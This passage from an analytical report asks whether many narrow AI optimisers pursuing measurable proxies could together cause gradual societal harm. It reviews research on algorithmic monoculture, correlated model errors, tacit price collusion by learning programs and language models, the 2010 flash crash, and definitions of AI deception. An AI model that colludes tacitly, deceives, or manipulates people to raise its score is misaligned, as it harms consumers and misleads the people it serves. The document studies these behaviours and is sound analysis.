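Only part of these replies applies to the narrow version of the argument. Price-setting software does not save its earnings or depose anybody, so the points about accumulated rents and Edward V are not relevant here. It still matters who the principal is. Agency theory studies whether an agent serves the party that hired it, and the grocer's software serves the grocer very well. But the parent who pays more for nappies at night is not a party to the contract. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a principal who loses from a badly chosen bonus will withdraw it, which is one reason the predicted losses stay modest. A principal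 has no such reason to withdraw it if the losses fall on somebody else.

Hanson's point about proportion still holds. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher who considered Christiano's scenario, observed that since the industrial revolution people have increasingly relied on proxies and pursued them harder, while life has kept getting better. The same could happen in the town. If more capable software expands the available effort from 10 units to 14 and puts all of it into *m*, true value is 3.74, slightly more than the 3.65 at the start, even though *u* has fallen to zero.

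That comfort depends on *m* being able to make up for a loss of *u*. Suppose instead that true value is √(*m* × *u*), so that each good is worthless without the other. The town's true value then starts at 3.16 and falls to zero when *u* reaches zero, however much *m* the software produces. Extra income can make up for a dull feed or an overpriced packet of nappies, but it is much less clear that it can make up for crime records that nobody can trust, because residents need those records to find out what else they have lost.

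## When many separate systems push the same way

Even if one price setter or feed ranker does some harm, the argument holds only if the harms of thousands of them add up. Ngo saw no good reason to think that millions of optimisers with simple goals would push in a unified direction, and expected their effects mostly to cancel out. For example, if one program makes a city's residents a little angrier and another makes them a little calmer, the city stays about the same.

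### What cancels and what adds up

A simple model tests the objection. Suppose that each of *n* systems affects the same outcome, such as how easily residents can find out what is true. Each system moves it by a shared push *b*, plus a random push of its own that averages zero and has a typical size (standard deviation) of *s*. The shared pushes add up to *n* × *b*. The random ones, if they are independent, largely cancel, so their typical total is only *s* × √*n*. With *b* = 0.05 and *s* = 1, the totals are:

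| Systems | Shared part | Typical random part |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 5 | 10 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 |

With 100 systems, Ngo's objection holds up well, because the random part is usually larger than the shared part. With 10,000, the shared part is five times as large as the random part. The two parts are equal when *n* = (*s*/*b*)², which is 400 here. Someone who studied a single system would see a push of 0.05 under random variation twenty times as large, and could reasonably conclude that the system had no direction. Halving *b* raises the break-even point to 1,600 systems but doesn't remove it.

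The objection therefore depends on whether the systems push the same way, and a shared push could also be beneficial. Ngo expected narrow AI to improve people's ability to steer society in many ways, and pointed out that Google's search engine gives people much better access to information even though Google optimises it mainly for easily measured quantities. If 10,000 translation tools each make it slightly easier for strangers to understand one another, those gains add up in the same way.

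The model also assumes that all the systems affect the same outcome. A grocer's pricing software and a police scheduling tool have little in common, so their effects add up only if they both change the same thing, such as how much money residents have or how much they trust public institutions.

The total also depends on whether the pushes are independent. Suppose any two random pushes have a correlation of just 0.01, perhaps because a few suppliers built most of the systems. The typical random total for 10,000 systems then rises from 100 to about 1,005, so the outcome would move a long way in a direction nobody could predict.

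### Where a shared push could come from

The simplest reason separate systems push the same way is that their owners choose the same proxies. Shops measure money and websites measure attention, whatever else they disagree about. Rival systems can then cancel out each other's effect on one outcome while adding to each other's effect on another. In Christiano's example, a campaign wants Bob to vote for Alice. Suppose it uses software to select persuasive messages. If her opponent's campaign buys similar software, the two may have little net effect on Bob's vote, but Bob now receives twice as many of these messages, and neither campaign is helping him work out what is true.

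Owners also buy from the same suppliers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May 2023, more than 60 percent of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used screening software from one vendor, HireVue. Separate suppliers may still work from similar materials. For language models, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to similar designs and training methods, and to overlapping training data, such as text derived from the web archive Common Crawl.

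Harm to outsiders is a less obvious source, because ignoring a harm doesn't by itself increase it. Suppose a grocer's software tries random price changes and keeps those that raise the margin. If a change's effect on the margin is unrelated to its effect on outsiders, the changes it keeps will help them as often as hurt them. But if the two effects follow bell curves and changes that raise the margin are slightly more likely to hurt outsiders, with a correlation of 0.06, the changes it keeps will hurt them by about 0.05 standard deviations on average, which is the *b* in the table. A correlation this weak would be hard to spot in one firm's records, and it seems plausible wherever part of a firm's gain is somebody else's loss. The correlation can also run the other way, as when a delivery company raises its margin by burning less fuel.

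Christiano argued, in reply to Ngo, that competition could push organisations in the same direction even if they began with different aims. Firms, governments and individuals pursue a mix of goals, and those with easily measured goals are more successful, so they come to control a growing share of resources. He assumed that measurable goals would become easier to pursue relative to other goals, but not that competition would get fiercer. He thought organisations that pursue measurable goals benefit mainly from being more coherent and stable.

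Ngo replied that this holds only where success depends on people who watch the metrics, and that elsewhere organisations that pursue bad metrics do worse. He argued that a company that maximises revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that seeks sustainable growth, and that an organisation that checks its employees' beliefs only in easily measured ways loses to one whose employees think usefully. He found the argument more worrying for organisations that depend on politicians who look only at simple metrics. But he thought politicians were under little pressure to pursue such metrics, since they ignore most of what economists recommend for raising GDP. Christiano countered that long-run earnings, user numbers and survival are easily measured goals too, and that firms exploit the close link between these goals and their short-term proxies.

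Ngo's reply is convincing when a bad metric harms the organisation that uses it. When the harm falls on outsiders, such as the victims who give up at the police front desk, the organisation doesn't have that reason to change, and the errors can build up uncorrected. Competitive pressure on institutions varies. A common direction is best measured across whole groups, such as sellers who use pricing algorithms or scientists choosing research topics.

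### Harm without a shared bias

Separate decisions can also make everyone worse off when none of them is biased toward harm. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess noticed that adding a road to a network can slow down all its traffic.

Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city every morning. The northern route starts with a narrow road, which takes *N*/100 minutes when *N* drivers use it, and ends with a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order. Drivers split evenly, so each narrow road carries 2,000 of them and takes 20 minutes. Everybody's journey takes 65 minutes.

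The city then builds a link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one, so short that crossing it takes no time. The first driver to try it uses both narrow roads and arrives in about 40 minutes. Others follow, until all 4,000 drivers use both narrow roads. Each narrow road now takes 40 minutes, so the journey takes 80. Nobody can save time by going back to an old route, which would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

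This is *Braess's paradox*. Drivers minimise travel time, which is what they care about, so the problem isn't a bad proxy. An app that gave every driver the fastest available route would leave them all with the 80-minute journey. Ngo's cancellation argument doesn't apply because it treats each system's effect as fixed, whereas the delay one driver causes depends on what the others do.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found a similar effect in hiring. *Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that this can reduce the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens. People usually worry instead that a shared algorithm will fail everywhere at once when conditions change, as a disease can wipe out a region that grows a single crop.

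In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor, which sells the same ranking to both. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

Here is a small case, worked out for this report with one of the ranking models they used. Three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. A human evaluator puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. (Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking 2 times less likely for the human and about 2.17 times less likely for the algorithm.) A firm's expected gain, in thousands of dollars, is:

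| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. If both use it, each gets 123.6, less than the 124.1 each would get if neither did. The combined total is highest when only one firm uses the algorithm, but the other firm can then gain by adopting it too.

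The loss occurs because the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If the algorithm ranks a weak candidate near the top, that one error can affect both hires. A separate evaluator would have assessed the candidates independently for the second firm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's main theorem is that, for any level of human accuracy, there is a more accurate algorithm that each of two firms will choose whatever the other does, although their combined hires would be better if both used people. The theorem holds under two conditions. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list. Second, the firm that hires second does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

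The proof begins with an algorithm as accurate as the human evaluators. By the first condition, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own human evaluator. The proof then improves the algorithm until that firm has no preference between the two. This also makes the rival a stronger competitor, so by the second condition the firm is worse off than if both had used people. A slight further improvement makes the algorithm the better choice for each firm, but their combined payoff is still lower than with two human evaluators.

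The calculated losses were mostly small. With three candidates and bell-shaped errors, the total could fall by about 4 percent. With three firms and four candidates, each firm got about 0.551 with the algorithm, compared with 0.552 without it. In one standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and in another example with 15 candidates, sharing is better than using an equally accurate independent evaluator. If the algorithm is much more accurate than people, both firms do better with it. But the model also allows candidates who cost more than they produce, and then the loss can turn a positive total into a negative one.

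Jon Kleinberg's earlier paper left open how large the loss could be. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) answers this for candidates whose value is never negative. Firms that pursue their own interests achieve at least half of the best possible total value, however many firms and sources of advice there are. The proof compares the outcome with the best possible set of hires. If other firms have already hired people who make up half of that set's value, the total is at least half the best. Otherwise, enough good candidates remain that some firm would gain by switching advisers if the total were any lower. The total must therefore be at least half the best when no firm wants to switch.

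The guarantee requires each source to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the loss has no limit if sources can violate this requirement without restriction. The guarantee therefore limits the damage from shared noise, but not from advice that is systematically wrong about somebody.

### Do real systems make the same mistakes?

Critics of monoculture often object that when many institutions use the same algorithm, the same person can be rejected everywhere. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes this more likely, but accepts that using several algorithms produces better information when each is about as good as the single one they replace.

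Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million job applications made between 2018 and 2022 to 156 employers, all of which used software from one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, a model then either recommended the applicant or did not, and employers usually rejected those it did not recommend. Ten percent of people who applied for four positions were recommended for none of them, as were 4 percent of those who applied for ten. The models turned down 41.8 percent of applications on average. If the decisions had been independent at that rate, about 3 percent of people applying for four positions would have been turned down every time, and about one in 6,000 of those applying for ten.

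They also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. In a simulation where people applied somewhat more widely than they do in reality, an applicant needed 25 applications to cut the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent. If the decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejection in that experiment was about as common as independent decisions would produce. But the economists had made their applicants about equally appealing, which gave employers little to agree on, so the comparison is weaker than it seems. Real applicants differ in ability, and Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of it, so they could not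 tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

Language models are easier to check for shared errors, because researchers can give them all the same questions and know the answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. If that continues, buying from several suppliers will protect people less as the models improve.

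They then simulated a labour market with real résumés, in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, almost everybody would get an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. But applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when firms used the same model, because the people one firm wanted were also wanted by other firms and could choose between them. Correlated decisions can therefore hurt some people repeatedly without making applicants worse off on average.

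Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independently several models vote. If *n* models have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, their votes contain about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. For nine models from seven families, judging how pairs of sentences relate, *ρ* was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise this above about 2.6. The majority was right on 72 percent of cases, compared with about 94 percent expected from independent voters of the same quality. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 cases, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent.

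Later results vary in how much a panel of models still helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 models judging product data were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet together they beat each individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3 percent of answers right, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

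Some of this agreement may come from how hard the questions are. If two models both pass the easy ones and fail the hard ones, their errors will coincide even if they have nothing else in common. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from Kim and colleagues' study and allowed each question its own difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own failures, so a mistake common to all the models looks like a hard question. When they began with OpenAI's models alone, these hardly seemed correlated, and the correlation appeared as they added models from other companies.

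Two other measurements suggest that difficulty is not the whole explanation. Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about each case. It accounted for only about 7 percent of the gap between 72 and 94 percent, or about 14 percent with a finer division of cases. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how often each pair among 38 models gave the same wrong answers with how often the remaining models gave those answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the excess agreement averaged about 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 for the least similar. Both averages are above chance but well below what raw agreement rates suggest.

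A borrower whom every lender misjudges has no other lender to turn to, whether the lenders share software or the case is simply hard. The reason matters a great deal for deciding whether AI caused the problem, because human loan officers might also have misjudged a hard case.

None of these results gives a value for *b* in the cancellation model, because models can be wrong about the same people while being too harsh on some and too generous to others, which moves society as a whole in no particular direction. Spiro (2026) measured direction in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* by asking GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because everyone who calls an event unlikely is wrong in the same direction when it happens. But all three models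 also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points respectively.

Spiro then looked for the same bias in people, using 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The site's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but after accounting for movement towards the eventual outcome, the remaining shift was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models. Across five topics, the forecasters' errors before ChatGPT already resembled the models' errors, which suggests that the models learned some of their bias from people.

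## Measured effects on groups: prices, trading and research

Markets are a fair test of Ngo's view that the effects of separate optimisers mostly cancel, because cancellation should be at least as likely between competitors as anywhere else. Rival sellers set their prices separately, and a seller that keeps its prices low takes customers from one that doesn't.

### How simple programs learn to overcharge

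Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two pricing programs in a simulated market. Each program sells one product, which costs 1 to make, and customers who find both products too expensive buy neither. In each period, the programs choose their prices at the same time from the same list of 15. The competitive price, at which neither program could earn more in that period by changing only its own price, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximizes their combined profit, is about 1.92.

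The programs use *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error learning method. Each program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the two firms might have charged in the last period (15 × 15 = 225 rows) and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that would follow from charging that price in that situation, with later profit counting slightly less than immediate profit. The program picks prices at random often at first, then less and less. Otherwise, it charges the price with the highest estimate in the current row.

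After each period, the program revises one cell. In the main experiment, the revised value is 85 percent of the old value plus 15 percent of a fresh estimate. The fresh estimate is the profit just earned plus 95 percent of the highest value in the new row. Suppose a cell holds 5.0, the program earns 0.3, and the highest value in the new row is 6.0. The cell becomes 0.85 × 5.0 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 0.95 × 6.0) = 5.15, so the program is slightly more likely to charge that price again. The table contains no description of the customers or the rival's method, and the programs exchange no messages.

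Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of programs at each setting and measured profits on a scale from 0 (competition) to 100 (monopoly). Average profits were between 70 and 90 across all the settings for learning and experimentation. In the main experiment, pairs that settled on one common price most often settled on 1.78.

High profits alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to discover that a price cut would be profitable. To check, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program then cut its price too, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money for the program that made it in more than 95 percent of cases. Economists reserve the word "collusion" for arrangements like this, in which sellers keep prices high because the others would punish any seller that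 undercut them.

| Market | Average profit gain (0 = competition, 100 = monopoly) |
|---|---:|
| Two firms | 85 |
| Three firms | 64 |
| Four firms | 56 |
| Two firms, large random swings in demand | 70 |
| Two firms, little weight on future profit | 16 |

The last row matters most for an argument about non-agentic systems. When the researchers cut the weight on next period's profit from 0.95 to 0.35, most of the gain disappeared, and up to 12 of the remaining 16 points could come from the restricted list of prices. Programs that could not remember the last period's prices also set nearly competitive prices. The hypothetical grocer's software, which keeps whatever raises the next day's margin, would therefore not learn this kind of collusion. A program can learn it without being able to simulate the future, but only if its score includes later profit.

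The main weakness of the result is that the programs learned slowly. With mid-range settings, they took 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is about eight years at one price every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, and firms could train their software in advance, but what a program learned with one partner was little use with another. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the gain fell from 85 to about 20. The gain then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original time.

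### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change immediately to a government unit, which passes the prices on to websites and phone apps. The government feared tacit collusion (collusion without an agreement) and wanted to help drivers find cheap petrol. But *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) points out that the same data let pricing software track every rival's prices perfectly.

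Such software became widely available in Germany in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) was the first field study of its effects. The researchers had no list of the stations that bought it, so they looked for abrupt changes in behaviour, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four such measures changed within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

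Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profits, such as having better managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a decision at headquarters is unlikely to depend on one station's manager. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent if every station adopted, but did not rise if only some did.

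In an earlier draft (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), which used slightly different measures, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre in two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing software. The rise began only about a year after the second station adopted it, which fits the slow learning in the simulations. Stations in these markets also became no more likely to match a rival's price increase, but more likely to match a cut immediately, so a rival that knows this has little reason to cut.

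These results are evidence against cancellation. The harm came from the combination of adopters, as in Braess's paradox, so a study of only lone adopters in small markets would have found no harm.

The study infers adoption from how prices behaved, and it does not show whether neighbouring stations used the same product. If they did, the supplier might have been coordinating them. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the firms. The 2021 draft also found a small benefit, a fall in the highest prices at adopting stations with no local competitor. The data end in December 2018, so the study does not show whether the higher margins lasted.

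Germany eventually restricted how stations change their prices, but because of the Iran war, not software. Since 1 April 2026, stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can cut them at any time. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (2026) estimates that the rule raised petrol margins by 5 to 6 cents a litre and had no significant effect on diesel margins. The petrol increase is larger than the 3.2 cents in the 2021 draft.

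The estimate covers only the first weeks of the rule, in a turbulent market. *The Optimal Reset-Hour of a Once-Daily Petrol Price Increase Limit* (Siemroth, 2026) reviews studies of a similar rule that Austria has had since 2011, and most of them found that it lowered prices, at least at first. *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (ntv, 2026) reports that by September the upper house of the German parliament was discussing whether to abolish Germany's rule. People noticed the high prices and the government acted within weeks, but its rule probably made petrol more expensive.

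### Language models and the law on rents

Newer pricing programs may not need years of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), had language models set prices and found that they quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes to the wording of the instructions considerably changed how high the prices went. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which simulated firms run by language models divided several product markets among themselves without communicating.

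These experiments weaken the objection about speed, but they are worse evidence for the argument about narrow systems. A language model is a general system trained on text about price wars and cartels, among many other things. If it avoids undercutting a rival, it may be drawing on that knowledge, which a Q-learning table doesn't have.

The law in most countries barely addresses either kind of program. Courts look for an agreement or communication between competitors, and Clark and Ershov note that a firm does not usually break competition law by adopting pricing software on its own initiative. Calvano and colleagues see one advantage for regulators in that an agency can demand a copy of a program and test it in a simulated market, which it cannot do with a sales manager.

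The best-known American case concerns more conventional conduct. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued it in 2024, alleging that it used competing landlords' confidential data to align their rents. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the department also objected to features that limited rent cuts and to meetings where rival property managers shared sensitive information.

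The two sides settled in November 2025. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, as Rico (2025) reported for the Associated Press, but it accepted a monitor for three years. It also agreed to stop using rivals' confidential data when it recommends rents and to stop training its models on data from active leases. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on mostly as before.

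The federal case against RealPage ended without a trial, so the court never decided whether the software had raised rents, or by how much. The settlement also does not address the German problem. It restricts the use of confidential data that landlords gave to a common supplier, an arrangement that people set up. Two programs that only track each other's public prices would comply with it.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

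Financial markets provide a much faster example that ended differently. The official account is CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the two American agencies that regulate futures and shares. Share prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion.

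The company had sold a similar number of contracts before, using human traders and programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 had taken more than five hours. This time it used a program whose only rule was to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume was a proxy for how much the market could absorb, and it might have been a reasonable one on an ordinary day.

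The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. Their programs soon began to sell what they had bought, largely to one another. This increased the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although there were few new buyers. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The value of waiting offers to buy fell to less than 1 percent of its level that morning.

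The trouble spread to individual shares when other programs bought in one market and sold in another, and when many automated traders reacted to the strange prices by withdrawing. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. In his statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded that there was no single culprit.

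A later paper, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, 2017), used records of individual trades and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. Their ordinary behaviour was enough to make the crash worse. According to American prosecutors, Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, was also manipulating the market that day. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. How much his spoofing contributed to the crash is disputed.

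At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, buyers returned, and most prices were back to sensible levels by about 3:00. The exchanges then cancelled the most extreme trades. From June 2010 they paused trading in individual shares after sharp price movements, and in 2013 they began to replace those pauses with limits on how far a price could move in a short time. But on 24 August 2015 the new limits caused nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds, and some made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth.

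The flash crash is strong evidence that simple programs can do serious damage together, even when each follows a rule that seems sensible by itself. It is poor evidence for a catastrophe that nobody can reverse, because everyone could see that a large company was worth more than a penny a share, and anyone who bought at that price stood to make money by correcting the error. The petrol stations' customers could not easily tell that they were being overcharged, since a margin that is 3 cents too high looks much like any other.

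Collusion between trading programs would be similarly hard to see. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated speculators that learn by trial and error. The speculators also earned more than competitive profits without communicating. Sometimes they did so by punishing one another, as in Calvano and colleagues' market. In other cases, a few unlucky losses led each of them to give up on aggressive trading, a learning bias they shared. Either way, market prices reflected less of the traders' information. Whether this happens on real exchanges is an open question.

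### Stories, research topics and proteins

Economists can estimate what prices would be in a competitive market. It is harder to say how varied a society's stories or research should be, so studies of this variety compare people who use AI with people who don't.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) randomly assigned writers of very short stories to work alone, to receive one story idea from a language model, or to receive up to five. Then 600 other people made 3,519 evaluations of the 293 finished stories without knowing which writers had received help. They rated stories by writers with access to five ideas about 8 percent higher for novelty than stories by unaided writers. The less creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another than the unaided stories were.

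Each writer does better by accepting the AI's help, but the stories as a whole become less varied. Kleinberg and Raghavan found the same conflict with two firms choosing a hiring algorithm. Hauser and Doshi say in the University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* that the problem could get worse over time, because writers who learn that readers prefer their AI-assisted stories have a reason to use AI more.

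It is less clear whether this loss of variety is general. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch found a similar loss when people used ChatGPT to brainstorm (*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, 2025). Ashkinaze and colleagues found the opposite in an experiment with more than 800 people (*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, 2024). Participants saw ideas from earlier participants, sometimes mixed with ideas from AI. Heavy exposure to AI ideas made the collection more diverse and left the quality of individual ideas unchanged. One plausible reason is that these participants saw several ideas by different people alongside the AI's, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers saw only the model's. None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether people would return to more varied ideas without the AI.

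The largest study of this kind, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), analysed 41.3 million papers from six scientific disciplines, going back to 1980. The researchers used a language model to identify papers whose research had used AI, and checked its classifications against experts' judgements. Most of the period came before chatbots, so many of the AI tools were narrow, such as programs that classify images.

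Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not and received 4.85 times as many citations, according to the University of Chicago, where one of the authors works. They also became leaders of research teams 1.4 years earlier. Yet AI-assisted research covered a 4.63 percent smaller range of topics, and the scientists working on it engaged with each other 22 percent less. The project's explanation, in the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, is that local incentives push scientists to optimise what is already known. Papers and citations are easily measured goals, and a tool that needs plenty of data is most useful in fields that already have it.

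The individual gains are probably exaggerated, because productive and ambitious scientists may be more likely to take up AI. The same problem affects the estimate of narrowing, since researchers in crowded, data-rich fields may have had more use for the tools, in which case AI did not draw them there. Even if AI caused the whole 4.63 percent narrowing, the effect is small, and a threefold increase in papers could still leave science covering more topics in total. The narrowing is relevant to the slow version of a catastrophe because no individual scientist could have noticed it. Finding it took an analysis of tens of millions of papers, and funders have no established way to correct it.

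Spam filters probably reduce spam even for people whose email provider has a poor one, because sending spam becomes less profitable when most providers block it. A bank's fraud filter, by contrast, could harm other banks' customers if it only sends thieves to those banks.

AlphaFold has brought a better-measured benefit. This Google DeepMind program does one job, predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Laboratories had worked out the shapes of some proteins by experiment, which is slow and expensive, and scientists had good reason to keep studying those proteins. If AI always drew research towards fields that already had plenty of data, AlphaFold should have made scientists focus on those proteins even more.

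Thousands of laboratories used the same narrow system, AlphaFold, with whatever errors it contains, yet their choice of subjects became broader. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold with proteins that did. Basic research on the first group grew by 15 to 40 percent relative to the second. This is probably because AlphaFold supplied information where it was missing, while many of the tools in Hao and colleagues' study work best where information is already abundant.

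Some of that increase may come from researchers shifting their attention away from other proteins, since the comparison is between the two groups. Hill and Stein found that the rate at which scientists determine structures by experiment has hardly changed, so scientists are still producing the evidence that would expose a wrong prediction. The gain has not yet reached patients, and there is no sign so far that early drug development has turned to the newly studied proteins.

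## How narrow systems come to deceive or manipulate

The German pricing software did nothing to stop drivers from noticing that they paid too much. The argument's third premise requires worse systems, which score better when people believe something false or act against their own judgement. Training then favours whatever produces these effects, because they raise the score. This can happen because the judge of a system's work makes mistakes, because the system plays a game in which misleading an opponent helps it win, or because its users can change in ways that make them easier to please.

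### Deception with and without intent

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. A system can meet this definition without intent, beliefs or goals of its own, as long as the false beliefs it causes form a pattern that its training explains.

Their definition is broad because they count imitating text as one of these outcomes. A language model that learns to continue human writing may repeat the common myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. But its training score depends only on matching the text, so the score would be just as high if no reader believed the claim. If deception means causing false beliefs *because* doing so raises the score, the model is mistaken but not deceptive.

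*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a formal definition of deception that requires intent. One party deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. The paper defines belief and intent by behaviour. A party believes a claim if it acts as though it had seen that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it seen that the claim was false. It intends an outcome if it would have been content to act differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

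They illustrate this with a small war game. An army is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and its enemy doesn't know which. The army defends or retreats, and the enemy sees this and decides whether to attack. The enemy does best by attacking only a weak army. The army gets 2 points if the enemy doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

In equilibrium, the army always defends, and the enemy would attack only if the army retreated. A weak army gets 2 points by defending, but would get 1 by retreating because the enemy would then attack. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the weak army would retreat and get 3. The weak army therefore defends in order to prevent the attack, and the enemy acts as though the army were strong, so all three conditions hold.

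Even this definition doesn't require the army to think. It depends on how a system would adapt if its actions had different effects, so a very simple program can qualify if training would then have taught it to act differently. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses a related definition to infer the intentions of trained programs from their behaviour. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter one, under which a system intends an effect only if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective.

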